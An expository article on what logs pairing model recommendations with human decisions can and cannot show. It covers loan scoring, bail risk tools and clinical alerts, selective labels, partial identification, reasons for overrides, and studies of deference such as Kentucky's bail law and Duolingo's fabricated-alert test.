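# Learning from human overrides of automated recommendations: what paired records of proposals and decisions can and cannot identify

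## What does a paired record contain, and what is it asked to show?

Many organisations use statistical models to propose decisions that a person then makes. For example, a scoring model proposes approving or refusing a loan before a bank's credit officer decides, and a risk assessment instrument proposes release or detention before a judge decides. Computer systems commonly log both the proposal and the decision. These logs are tempting evidence because they pair the two for each case, often with a result added some months later.

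A paired record is a log entry that holds both a model's recommendation and an operator's final decision for the same case. The recommendation is the decision the model proposes, with or without a score. The operator is the person who sees the case and makes the final decision. That decision is an override if it differs from the recommendation and an acceptance if it matches, whether or not the operator agreed with the model. The override rate is the share of recommendations that end in an override.

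Consumer lenders have long used "override" in this sense. The *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, distinguishes two kinds in a chapter dated March 2007. A low-side override approves an applicant who falls short of the scoring system's criteria, and a high-side override declines an applicant whom the system would have approved.

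Take an invented lender whose model scores 1,000 applications:

| Model recommends | Applications | Officer approves | Of these, default | Officer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 700 | 630 | 63 | 70 |
| Refuse | 300 | 60 | 12 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 690 | 75 | 310 |

The officers overrode 70 recommendations to approve and 60 recommendations to refuse, so the override rate is 130 in 1,000, or 13%. The FDIC manual also defines a rate for each direction, with its own denominator. The high-side rate here is 70 out of 700, or 10%, and the low-side rate is 60 out of 300, or 20%. The lender knows nothing further about the 310 refused applicants, because they received no loan and so had nothing to repay.

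### The notation

Let R be the recommendation and D the final decision, each coded 1 for approve and 0 for refuse. X is the model's input features, such as income, existing debts and payment history. U is private information about the case that was available to the operator but not to the model, such as a letter from a new employer confirming a higher salary. The log contains R, D and usually X, but it contains U only where operators wrote down what they knew.

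Y is the outcome, here 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if the borrower defaults. Each case has two potential outcomes, whichever decision the officer actually made. Y(1) is the outcome if the officer approved the case, and Y(0) is the outcome if the officer refused it. The realised outcome is the potential outcome under the decision taken, Y = Y(D). The potential outcome under the other decision is the counterfactual.

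McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, put these quantities in causal order. The model turns X into R, and the operator chooses D in response to R and U. The outcome depends on both D and U, so U is a source of confounding. The paper also allows for no recommendation, as a third value of R. A log should record that value separately from a recommendation to refuse, since an operator cannot override a recommendation that was never made.

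Operators also react to things that carry little information. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, distinguishes U from noise. It gives a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo as examples of U, and includes demeanour and the judge's own fatigue among its examples of noise. A bare paired record contains neither U nor noise, so it can't show whether an override was based on useful information or on something like fatigue.

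The notation carries an assumption of its own. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on a statistical framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues, spells it out: the outcome in a case depends only on the decision applied to that case. How the decision came about makes no difference, and neither do decisions in other cases. A borrower whom the officer approved against the model must then repay or default just as the same borrower would have done after automatic approval. That is plausible for a loan on identical terms. It is less plausible if officers who reverse a refusal also cut the credit limit. (Codings vary between papers, too. D'Amour writes 0 for granting the loan and 1 for a default, the reverse of the coding used here.)

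### When the outcome appears

How much of Y(0) and Y(1) ever reaches the log depends on the kind of decision.

When a planner raises a demand forecast from 400 units to 500, the change does not affect how many customers want the product, so the organisation can compare both forecasts with actual demand. But if the shop orders stock based on the forecast and sells out, the till records only sales, which may be lower than demand.

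A lender can see whether a borrower repays only if the loan is made. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. D'Amour met it as a graduate student while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. He could check the model's refusals against repayment data when loan officers had made the loan, but he had no such data for loans the model would have made and the officers had refused. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that bail has the same structure, because only released defendants can miss a court date or commit a new offence while free.

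In such cases one potential outcome is often known by definition. McLaughlin and Spiess use hiring as their example. An applicant has a latent ability Y\*, either good (1) or bad (0), which the hiring decision does not alter. Hiring costs c, between 0 and 1, so the firm's net benefit is Y(1) = Y\* − c if it hires and Y(0) = 0 if it does not. Given X and U, the best rule is to hire whenever the probability that the applicant is good is at least c. The firm knows Y(0) for every applicant but does not observe Y\* for those it rejects.

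Lenders have long faced this gap and have mostly filled it by assumption. According to the scoring chapter of the FDIC manual (2024), model builders take a sample that typically includes at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, and then infer how the rejected applicants would have performed, a practice called reject inference. The chapter's reason for inferring rather than lending is that few banks would make loans they expect to lose money on just to improve a model.

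Medical treatment is an even harder case because the decision changes the outcome. A treated patient who recovers might have recovered anyway. The effect of treatment on a patient is the difference Y(1) − Y(0), but a log records only Y(1) for a treated patient and only Y(0) for an untreated one. In McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, the ideal rule is to treat a patient when the expected difference, given X and U, is at least zero. A model without access to U can at best learn the average difference among patients who share X.

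The choice of outcome matters here as much as the type of decision. Repayment can be observed only if the bank lends. Whether an applicant is better off a year later can be observed even if the bank refuses the loan, but the loan itself affects this outcome, so using it means the same 1,000 applications pose the treatment problem.

### Identified and estimated precisely

A quantity is identified if, given stated assumptions, someone could compute it from unlimited data of the kind recorded. Identification is separate from precision, which depends on the number of records.

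In the loan table, the default rate among the approvals made against the model is identified. It is 12 out of 60, or 20%, with a sampling margin of about ten percentage points either way, which 6,000 such loans would shrink to about one point. This rate describes the applicants whom officers chose to approve, and may not apply to the 240 whom they left refused. The default rate that the 310 refused applicants would have had is not identified, and a log a thousand times as long would not identify it, because refused applicants have no loans to repay.

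Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) define the gap precisely in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*. Two recommendations, two decisions and two values of Y(1) divide the applicants into eight groups. The log gives the size of each of the four groups with D = 1. In the example, these are the 567 repayers and 63 defaulters whom both model and officer approved, and the 48 repayers and 12 defaulters whom the officer approved against the model. For the groups with D = 0, the log gives only the total for each recommendation. The 70 applicants whom the officer refused against the model include an unknown number of would-be repayers, and so do the 240 whom both turned down. The probability P(R = r, D = 0, Y(1) = y) can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and P(R = r, D = 0).

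A quantity is partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a range, whose ends are called bounds. Guerdan and colleagues first work out the range as if the data were unlimited, then estimate it from a finite sample. This order is worth copying because a narrow confidence interval doesn't make an estimate reliable if the estimate depends on a guess about the refused applicants.

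Assumptions can close the gap without more records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who select cases using information the algorithm lacks, and reports partial identification for that setting. It obtains exact values by also assuming that selection is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded features, and that cases of every recorded kind have a real chance of selection. For the lender, the first assumption means that what officers privately know about an applicant's chances of repaying plays no part in whom they approve. The lender cannot test this assumption with the log, because the outcomes that might refute it are missing.

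### The questions organisations ask

Managers tend to use the same log to judge whether the model is good, whether the operators are good, whether overriding helped, whether to retrain the model, and whether to give operators less discretion. They often discuss all of these questions in one meeting and can easily mistake the answer to one for an answer to the others.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi show why that fails. They separate how well a tool predicts, how it compares with unaided human judgement, and how its advice affects people's decisions. A tool may predict reasonably well but no better than judges do. Even a tool that beats judges in a direct comparison may not improve their decisions, for instance because they routinely disregard its advice.

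A paired record can't always show whether overriding helped, although that seems the most natural question to answer with one. If Y measures benefit to the organisation, the answer is the average of Y(D) − Y(R) over the cases in which D and R differ. Y(R) is never observed in these cases because the recommendation wasn't followed. The lender can still fill it in for the 60 loans made against the model, since following the model would have meant no loan and no loss, but it can't do so for the 70 refusals.

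Retraining also raises the question of whether the operator's decision can be treated as the correct answer for a case. Whether to narrow operators' discretion depends on future cases in which they would have overridden the recommendation but are no longer allowed to.

US bank regulators have interpreted high override rates in conflicting ways. The FDIC manual tells examiners to determine how overrides affect asset quality, and warns that a high volume of them is "equivalent to having no cut-off score", which suggests that staff should override less often. Guidance on model risk issued in 2011 by the OCC, the regulator of national banks, said instead that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, is often a sign that the model needs revision. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* says that frequent overrides suggest a mismatch between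 the scoring system and the lender's own policies or objectives. A rate of 13% is compatible with all three interpretations, so a bank can't choose between them without knowing or assuming something about whether the staff or the model was right.

The federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 text on April 17, 2026, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not mention overrides. Under it, banks should compare model outputs with real-world outcomes, but a lender has those outcomes only for loans that somebody approved.

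### What the pair adds to the decision

Adding the model's recommendations to a record of decisions shows where the model and the officers disagreed. From the decisions alone, the lender knows that it made 690 loans, of which 75 defaulted, and refused 310 applicants. With the recommendations, it also knows that replacing the officers' decisions with the model's would change 130 decisions and leave the other 870 unchanged.

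Guerdan and colleagues build their method on this. Count a decision as correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. The model's accuracy minus the officers' accuracy is then

P(R correct, D wrong) − P(D correct, R wrong).

Cases in which R and D agree appear in neither term. The 240 applicants whom both refused therefore drop out of the comparison, although nobody will ever learn whether they would have repaid. The comparison still depends on the unknown outcomes of the 70 applicants whom the model would have approved and the officer refused. D'Amour identifies the same group and calls it an ambiguous set. Calculating a separate range for each policy and subtracting one from the other gives a needlessly wide answer, because the uncertainty about the 240 enters both ranges. Whether comparing the policies directly gives a narrower range depends on the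 measure. Guerdan and colleagues find that it doesn't for the share of approved applicants who repay, since applicants whom both policies refuse never enter that calculation.

An organisation that kept only its decisions can sometimes build the pairs afterwards. D'Amour notes that an analyst can run a model on past cases, because its inputs are on file, but cannot rerun a loan officer's judgement. In pairs built this way, the officer never saw the recommendation, so D is the unassisted decision and the pair compares the officer with the model. In a live log, the officer read the recommendation before deciding, so the pair compares the model alone with an officer who had its advice. The log does not record what the officer would have decided without that advice.

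## Why do operators override, and what does the override rate show?

The invented lender's officers could have had many reasons for their 130 overrides. An officer who refuses an applicant against the model's recommendation may have private information, such as news of a coming redundancy. She may have the same facts as the model but rank applicants differently, perhaps because a missed payment worries her more. She may agree with the model's ranking but tolerate less risk, or she may have another goal, such as avoiding complaints. Other causes have little to do with the applicant. The officer may have no time to check a document (workflow), or a bank rule may require a guarantor (protocol). She may refuse a type of loan she has never handled, to be safe (lack of skill), or click the wrong button (a slip). The log records all of these refusals the same way, as R = 1, D = 0.

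### Threshold and ranking

Suppose a lender earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default. At a default risk of p, lending is profitable on average if 1 − p is greater than 4p, so the model recommends approval when p is below 20%. An officer accepts every risk score but thinks a default costs 9 units, including staff time spent on collection, so her cut-off is 10%.

| Applicant | Default risk, agreed by both | Model | Officer | Override? |
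|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | Approve | Approve | No |
| B | 8% | Approve | Approve | No |
| C | 13% | Approve | Refuse | Yes |
| D | 18% | Approve | Refuse | Yes |
| E | 27% | Refuse | Refuse | No |

She overrides two recommendations out of five, or 40%, without disputing any of the scores. She and the model's designers disagree about what a default costs, so more data on who defaults would not settle their disagreement. The bank can look for that cost in its accounts. If a default costs 4 units, she is too cautious, and if it costs 9, the model's cut-off is too high.

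A different officer might think D a safer borrower than B, and approve D while refusing B. No cut-off on the model's score would produce both decisions. Unless she has another goal or has made a slip, she has either read the facts differently or knows something the model does not. In this case, repayment data would help show whether she is right.

Logged scores help a little in telling these reasons apart. If an officer differs from the model only in using a stricter cut-off, every override is a refusal with a score between the two cut-offs, here 10% and 20%. An officer who overrides in both directions must be doing more than applying a different cut-off. But the lender's totals, 70 overrides in one direction and 60 in the other, don't show that any single officer overrides in both directions, because a strict officer and a lenient one would together produce both kinds while accepting every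 score. A cluster of overrides near the model's cut-off doesn't prove that risk tolerance is the cause either, since a small piece of private information is also most likely to change a decision there.

### Goals, rules and skill

For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in US pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there run a risk assessment on a defendant, which produces a recommendation to release or detain. They may replace that recommendation with their own before sending one to the judge.

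Pretrial risk assessments generally define danger as rearrest or failure to appear in court. One officer also considered harm to the defendant, and overrode recommendations to release people she feared would go home and die of an overdose. Another opposed release in rape cases whatever the instrument recommended, because "I don't want it to come back on me". Both officers could have taken these positions while accepting the score's prediction about rearrest.

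Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, sort clinicians' overrides of AI recommendations into five types:

| Type | Why the clinician departs from the recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Has information about the patient that the system lacks | The patient admits to not taking a medicine, and the chart does not mention it |
| Judgement | Has the same information and disagrees | An experienced doctor rejects a drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6 |
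| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks time, staff or tools | No time to counsel the patient, so the clinician leaves it until next week |
| Protocol | Must follow an institutional rule | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to carry it out | A nurse practitioner who has never started this drug refers the patient instead |

The judgement type covers both ranking and threshold disagreements, though an organisation would need different evidence to settle each. No type on the list covers slips or fear of blame.

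The paper's main example concerns SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that guidelines recommend for heart failure. Suppose that 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override a recommendation to start one because they are unsure of their skill. The recommendation is sound, and the clinicians need support in carrying it out. But the 70% override rate looks like evidence against the drug, and a model retrained on the raw log would stop recommending it.

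Singh and colleagues stipulate the cause in this hypothetical case, but they acknowledge that in real logs "override type is not directly observed". They would infer the type from what the clinician did instead, the clinician's past overrides, how other clinicians responded to similar recommendations, and any stated reason. In a second illustration, the override rate is 15% among experienced internists, 55% among mid-career nurse practitioners and 80% among those early in their careers. They attribute the gradient to skill, but the same rates could arise if junior staff saw patients for whom the drug was riskier, or if senior doctors had stopped reading the recommendations. They also warn that highly capable clinicians may share a bias. The framework grew out of a single deployment, and its validation was still under way when the paper appeared. Its five override types are a good checklist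 of possible causes, but nobody has yet shown that an analyst can sort real overrides into them correctly.

### What medication alerts show

The largest body of evidence on override rates comes from prescribing software. When a doctor enters an order that seems to conflict with a patient's allergies, kidney function or other drugs, the software displays an alert, which the doctor overrides by going ahead with the order. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules rather than a statistical model, but the paired record has the same form.

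*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review preprint that has not been peer reviewed, estimates an average rate of 79.8% for drug interaction alerts alone.

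The share of overrides judged appropriate varies widely between studies. It ran from 29.4% to 100% in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, while O'Sullivan and colleagues found inappropriate shares from 3.2% to over 90%. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, found that the share also varied widely within one hospital. Over three years, clinicians at a 793-bed teaching hospital overrode 73.3% of allergy, drug interaction and duplicate drug alerts. Reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate overall, but the share was 98% for duplicate drug alerts and 2.2% for suggestions to change a drug because of poor kidney function.

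Similar override rates can hide large differences in how often the overrides are appropriate. For one intensive care study, Poly and colleagues list override rates of about 80% for allergy alerts, 82% for dose alerts and 87% for drug interaction alerts. The shares of those overrides that were appropriate were 83%, 85% and zero, respectively.

In most of these studies, pharmacists or doctors judged whether an override was "appropriate" by checking the patient's chart and the stated reason for the override against criteria based on published guidelines. Pairs of reviewers agreed closely, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.79 and 0.97. This shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but not that the patients did well. Only five of the 23 studies looked at adverse drug effects. A reviewer working from the chart may also miss the private information that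 led the prescriber to override.

High rates for individual prescribers are no easier to interpret. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) picked the 62 primary care providers with the highest override rates for drug interaction alerts and sampled eight overrides from each. Reviewers judged 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate, so a provider can be among the most frequent overriders and still have good reasons most of the time. The sample included no providers who rarely overrode, so it can't show whether frequent overriders were better or worse than their colleagues.

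The override rate also depends on who receives an alert and for which patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) studied an alert about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the drugs' breakdown. Emergency clinicians overrode it 4% of the time, family and internal medicine doctors 52%, and rheumatologists 57%. Patients' histories seem to matter even more. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and, by subtraction, about 4% of the rest. Many of those who overrode may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate it again, which is one of the most common reasons for overrides in Poly and colleagues' review.

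### What stated reasons add

Many systems ask the operator to pick a reason from a list before overriding. These reasons can show that an override was not a disagreement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert that recommended blood pressure treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, or 59.6%. In 650 of those overrides, they chose one of three reasons that did not reject the recommendation: they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. In another 182 cases, doctors clicked "remind me next visit", which the study counted as deferral. Counting deferrals as overrides would have raised the rate to 74.3%.

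The override rate also depends on other coding choices. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022), researchers noticed that many doctors dropped an order after an alert and then entered it again. They counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override, which they had not done in earlier work. Two hospitals whose doctors behave identically could report different rates if only one counts these repeat orders.

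Reason codes are a weak source of evidence because busy people can choose any code just to dismiss the prompt. The reasons that Poly and colleagues list for overriding drug interaction alerts include "other" without an explanation. Even "will monitor", one of the most common choices, describes what the doctor plans to do next but doesn't explain why the alert was unpersuasive. And an officer who overrides out of fear of blame is unlikely to record that reason.

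When people explain an override in a comment, the comment can be very informative about the system. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, studied the alert rules at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston. Of 282 rules that fired over nearly two years, 120 had drawn at least ten override comments. One reviewer read up to 50 comments for each of these 120 rules and checked them against patients' charts and the rule's logic, and a second reviewer checked the overall findings. They classed 62 rules as broken and 13 as improvable, together 27% of the 282. A single alert that contradicted the rule's logic was enough to class the rule as broken, so the count doesn't show how often each rule misfired.

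One of the broken rules warned of low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug. It also fired whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" in place of a number. After the repair, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. Another rule recommended a beta blocker for patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the software filed that drug under a different class. The doctors who overrode these mistaken alerts did not disagree with the medical advice behind them.

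How often clinicians commented on a rule did not predict whether it was faulty. Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by comment frequency and got an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.487, where random order gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking them by the share of comments that contained words or punctuation suggesting annoyance raised the AUC to 0.723. Of the top 20 rules in that ranking, 16 were faulty, against about 12 expected by chance. The hospital group began emailing each day's comments to the staff who maintain the alerts. Hospitals with too many comments to read may now be able to summarise them with a language model, as *Why do users override alerts?* (2024) did for 3,919 comments on eight alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

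Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that some users explained an override by deferring to another person, who often could not see the explanation.

### Being watched

Some overrides come from concern about how following the model looks to others. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) tested this with 220 US participants recruited online. Each classified 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After giving a first answer, participants saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it if it differed. Almog told them, truthfully, that the AI was 85% accurate. A $5 bonus depended only on whether their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct.

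All participants had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won the bonus. The treatment was to tell half of them at the start that the researcher on the call would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average participant.

Expecting a review made participants more likely to reject the AI's advice. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they kept their own answer about 28% of the time, compared with about 21% in the control group. Their final accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 80.9% in the control group. First answers were equally accurate in both groups, which suggests that the drop in accuracy came from rejecting good advice.

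Almog estimates that the answers participants kept because of the treatment were right only about 25% of the time. That estimate assumes the AI was 85% accurate in those rounds too, but the AI was probably less accurate when it disagreed with people, since they tend to agree on easy images. If every answer they agreed on was correct, the AI was right in about 73% of disagreements, and the answers kept because of the treatment were right only about 13% of the time. Either way, the AI's advice was right about 60 percentage points more often than the answers participants kept instead.

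The participants were strangers doing a low-stakes task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a bank or hospital. In an exploratory analysis, non-white participants accounted for the effect, a finding that needs repeating in a larger sample. At work, people might instead accept more recommendations, because, as Almog points out, someone who rarely follows an AI may look resistant to new technology. A manager who announces a review of how often staff follow the model may therefore raise or lower the override rate.

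### What a rise in the rate can signal

The lender's override rate can rise from 13% to 16% without any change in how its officers treat each kind of recommendation. They override 10% of recommendations to approve and 20% of recommendations to refuse. If a recession raises the share of recommendations to refuse from 30% to 60%, the overall rate becomes 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%.

A rise in the override rate can also follow from a fault in the model, a new bank policy, less experienced staff, a change in what the log counts as an override, or a manager's announcement, so the total alone can't show that either the model or the operators have got worse. A rise is still a good reason to investigate, starting with a breakdown of the rate by type of recommendation, direction, score and operator. If the rise is confined to one alert rule and began on the day of a software update, the update probably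 caused it. If it is confined to new staff, it makes more sense to examine their training.

A steady override rate isn't reassuring, because it can mask large differences between groups of operators. Clinicians overrode the painkiller alert 34% to 40% of the time each year from 2020 to 2024, but the rate ranged from 4% to 57% across specialties. A low rate may mean only that operators accept whatever the system recommends.

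Research on alert fatigue, in which too many irrelevant alerts lead clinicians to dismiss them all, does not appear to offer managers a "healthy" band of override rates, such as 5% to 15%, outside which they should step in. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined fatigue measurably, by the number of alerts. A stated range of unacceptable override rates would also have counted as a definition if the review had attributed such rates to overload or desensitisation. Ray and colleagues add that similar override rates for every type of alert would be stronger evidence of fatigue than a high rate for one type, because clinicians may have misjudged that type. They recommend watching for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, which requires someone to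 judge which responses are appropriate and gives no universal figure.

Virginia's state guidelines allow pretrial officers to override at most 15% of the risk assessment's recommendations. Riley found that officers could avoid this limit by explaining mitigating or aggravating circumstances to the court in writing without recording a formal override. One officer described going back to change a defendant's answers on employment and drug history in borderline cases to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes keeping the new result, which also does not add to the override rate.

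## Does accepting a recommendation mean agreeing with it?

When a Virginia pretrial officer changed a defendant's answers and kept the new recommendation, the log recorded an acceptance. The hypothetical lender's 870 acceptances could also have come about in different ways. One loan officer may have studied the application, decided to approve it and then seen that the model recommended approval. Another may have meant to refuse until the recommendation changed her mind, and a third may have clicked "accept" without opening the file.

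Let D(0) be the unassisted decision, which the operator would have made without seeing the recommendation, and D(1) the decision the operator makes after seeing it. The number in brackets marks whether the operator saw the recommendation, whereas in Y(0) and Y(1) it marks the decision. A live log contains only D(1), so D(0) is missing in the same way as a counterfactual outcome.

### Four types of case, two log entries

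| Type of case | D(0) | D(1) | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have agreed anyway | Matches R | Matches R | Acceptance |
| Switched to follow | Differs from R | Matches R | Acceptance |
| Held firm | Differs from R | Differs from R | Override |
| Switched away | Matches R | Differs from R | Override |

The log can't show whether an officer who accepted a recommendation would have made the same decision anyway or switched to follow the model. Nor can it show whether an officer who overrode a recommendation would have decided differently anyway or switched away from it, perhaps to avoid looking dependent on a machine. The same officer may respond differently from case to case, so these categories describe cases rather than officers.

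An officer who changes her decision to match the recommendation is deferring to it in a broad sense. This isn't always a mistake, because she may sensibly conclude that the recommendation reflects something she missed. Automation bias is the narrower failing of accepting an automated output without checking it properly. It can occur even when the officer would have agreed anyway. For example, she might approve an application without reading it when she would also have approved it after reading it. The decision is the same, but the lender has paid for a check she didn't do.

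Suppose the lender learns that its officers, working alone, would have matched the model in 780 of the 1,000 cases. It might estimate this by running the model on cases from before the model was introduced, if neither the applicants nor the officers have changed much. With the recommendation on screen, the officers match the model in 870. The difference of 90 is the number of cases in which seeing the recommendation led an officer to agree with it, minus the number in which seeing it led an officer to disagree. If it never led an officer to disagree, it led officers to agree in exactly 90 cases. If it caused all 130 overrides, it led officers to agree in 220.

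In general, if a is the acceptance rate and g is the rate at which unassisted decisions match the recommendation, the share of cases that switched to follow the recommendation lies between max(0, a − g) and min(a, 1 − g). An ordinary log contains a but not g, so from the log alone, the number of decisions that officers switched to follow the model could be anything from none to all 870.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

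*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in the law to estimate how much recommendations influenced bail judges in Kentucky. Pretrial officers scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on a checklist, mostly about criminal history. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The officer could tell the judge the risk level, but not the score, in a phone call that lasted a few minutes and ended with a bail decision.

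On June 8, 2011, a new state law began recommending release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for all defendants at low or moderate risk. High-risk defendants got no recommendation. The study covers about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, and the scoring method stayed the same throughout. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

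Defendants who score 13 and 14 are nearly alike in predicted risk, but after the law only those with 13 received the recommendation. Comparing the two groups only after the law would not isolate the recommendation's effect, because a score of 14 also changes the label from "moderate" to "high", and defendants just above the cut-off are more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law too, so Albright measured the jump in lenient bail at the cut-off in each period and subtracted one from the other.

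| Cut-off | Jump before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (recommendation stops here after the law) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (same recommendation on both sides) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Only 16% of defendants who scored 14 received lenient bail, so 6.2 percentage points is an increase of nearly 40%. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the increase may have come from judges hearing the label for the first time.

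The lower cut-off provides a way to estimate the size of this problem, because the label changes there but the recommendation does not. The jump before the law was 80% of the jump after it, which suggests that judges had already used risk levels in about 80% of cases. On that basis, the label's full effect at the upper cut-off is at most 6.5 / 0.8, or 8.1 points. A fifth of that, 1.6 points, might be included in the 6.2. Albright therefore puts the recommendation's own effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase in lenient bail of 30% to 40% for these marginal cases. That range does not account for uncertainty in the underlying estimates, although the figures from before the law are noisy and cover less than three months.

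Across all low- and moderate-risk cases, lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%. If the rate would otherwise have stayed at 31%, judges accepted the recommendation in about 46% of these cases. About 31 of every 46 acceptances would then have happened without the law, provided it did not cause any judge to switch away from leniency. A log that began in June 2011 would show the 46% acceptance rate, but researchers could not use it to separate the acceptances the law caused from those that would have happened anyway.

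Kentucky's judges had access to the risk level in both periods, so D(0) here means a decision made with the prediction but without a proposed action. Also removing the prediction would answer a different question. An organisation that compares assisted with unassisted decisions therefore has to specify what it removed.

### Why would a recommendation matter if the judge already knows the risk?

If a recommendation worked only by conveying the prediction, judges who already had the prediction should not have changed their decisions. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, while a needless detention stays hidden. When the law has recommended release, Albright says, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature" (quoted in McKay, 2025, *Who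 decides?*).

A hypothetical example shows how this changes a decision. Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time and the judge receives 1 unit of criticism for detaining someone, so setting money bail brings 0.5 units on average. If misconduct after lenient bail brings 4 units, lenient bail brings less criticism on average when the chance of misconduct is below 12.5%. If a recommendation reduces those 4 units to 2.5, the cut-off rises to 20%. A defendant with a 16% chance of misconduct now gets lenient bail, although the estimated risk has not changed. In the terms used earlier for overrides, the recommendation has moved the judge's threshold without changing the ranking of defendants.

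Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a label to see that these defendants are low risk, yet lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too, from 66%. This is good evidence that something other than new information caused the change, but weaker evidence that the cause was blame. The recommendation was written into a statute, so judges may have followed it out of respect for the legislature, and having to state even a brief reason for an override gave them a small incentive to go along.

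Public pressure can also make judges more likely to follow recommendations to detain. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. The data cover 38,953 cases and 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election in 2017 (online appendix). Overall, judges released 67% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining. Just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow these recommendations, but their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct changed little, so Angelova and colleagues concluded that this kind of scrutiny does not make judges use the algorithm more effectively.

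An approaching election gives a judge no new facts about the defendant, so the rise in acceptances can't reflect better knowledge of the cases. It need not reflect more deference either. A judge who fears the voters may detain more high-risk defendants whatever the algorithm recommends. This moves D(0) towards the recommendation, so more decisions match it. A lender would see the same pattern if a recession made its loan officers more cautious and they agreed with more of the model's refusals.

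### Proctors and fabricated alerts

An organisation can test for deference by inserting recommendations that it knows to be wrong. In the talk *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, Duolingo software engineer Lee (2026) describes such a check at the Duolingo English Test, an online exam whose results colleges and visa authorities use. The talk is based on the paper *When Machines Mislead* (2025). Software flags typing patterns that suggest a candidate is copying a text rather than composing one, and human proctors review the video and decide whether to uphold the alert.

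The researchers took past sessions with no cheating and no detector alarms, added fabricated alerts pointing to particular moments, and sent the sessions to proctors as ordinary work. The proctors, who consistently scored above 90% on accuracy checks, upheld half of the fabricated alerts. The results did not affect any candidate.

In most of these acceptances, the proctor probably would not have flagged the candidate without the alert, since the footage showed no cheating. The 50% may still overstate the alerts' effect, because proctors working without alerts would sometimes flag an honest candidate by mistake. The proctors were not simply agreeing with every alert, since they rejected about half of the false alerts but only 9% of the genuine ones.

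Duolingo then changed the written guidelines but not the software. The new version called alerts preliminary and required proctors to find independent evidence in the video before upholding one. Proctors then rejected 71% of fabricated alerts, up from 50%, and 13% of genuine ones, up from 9%. The researchers compared two successive studies instead of assigning proctors to guidelines at random, so something else may have changed between the studies.

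Whether the new guidelines help also depends on how often alerts are false in practice. They lead to 21 more rejections per 100 false alerts and 4 more per 100 genuine ones. If fewer than 16% of alerts are false, the extra rejections include more genuine alerts than false ones. That may be acceptable where a false accusation can lose someone a college place. Under either set of guidelines, a developer who treated upheld alerts as confirmed cheating would be training the detector on some of its own errors.

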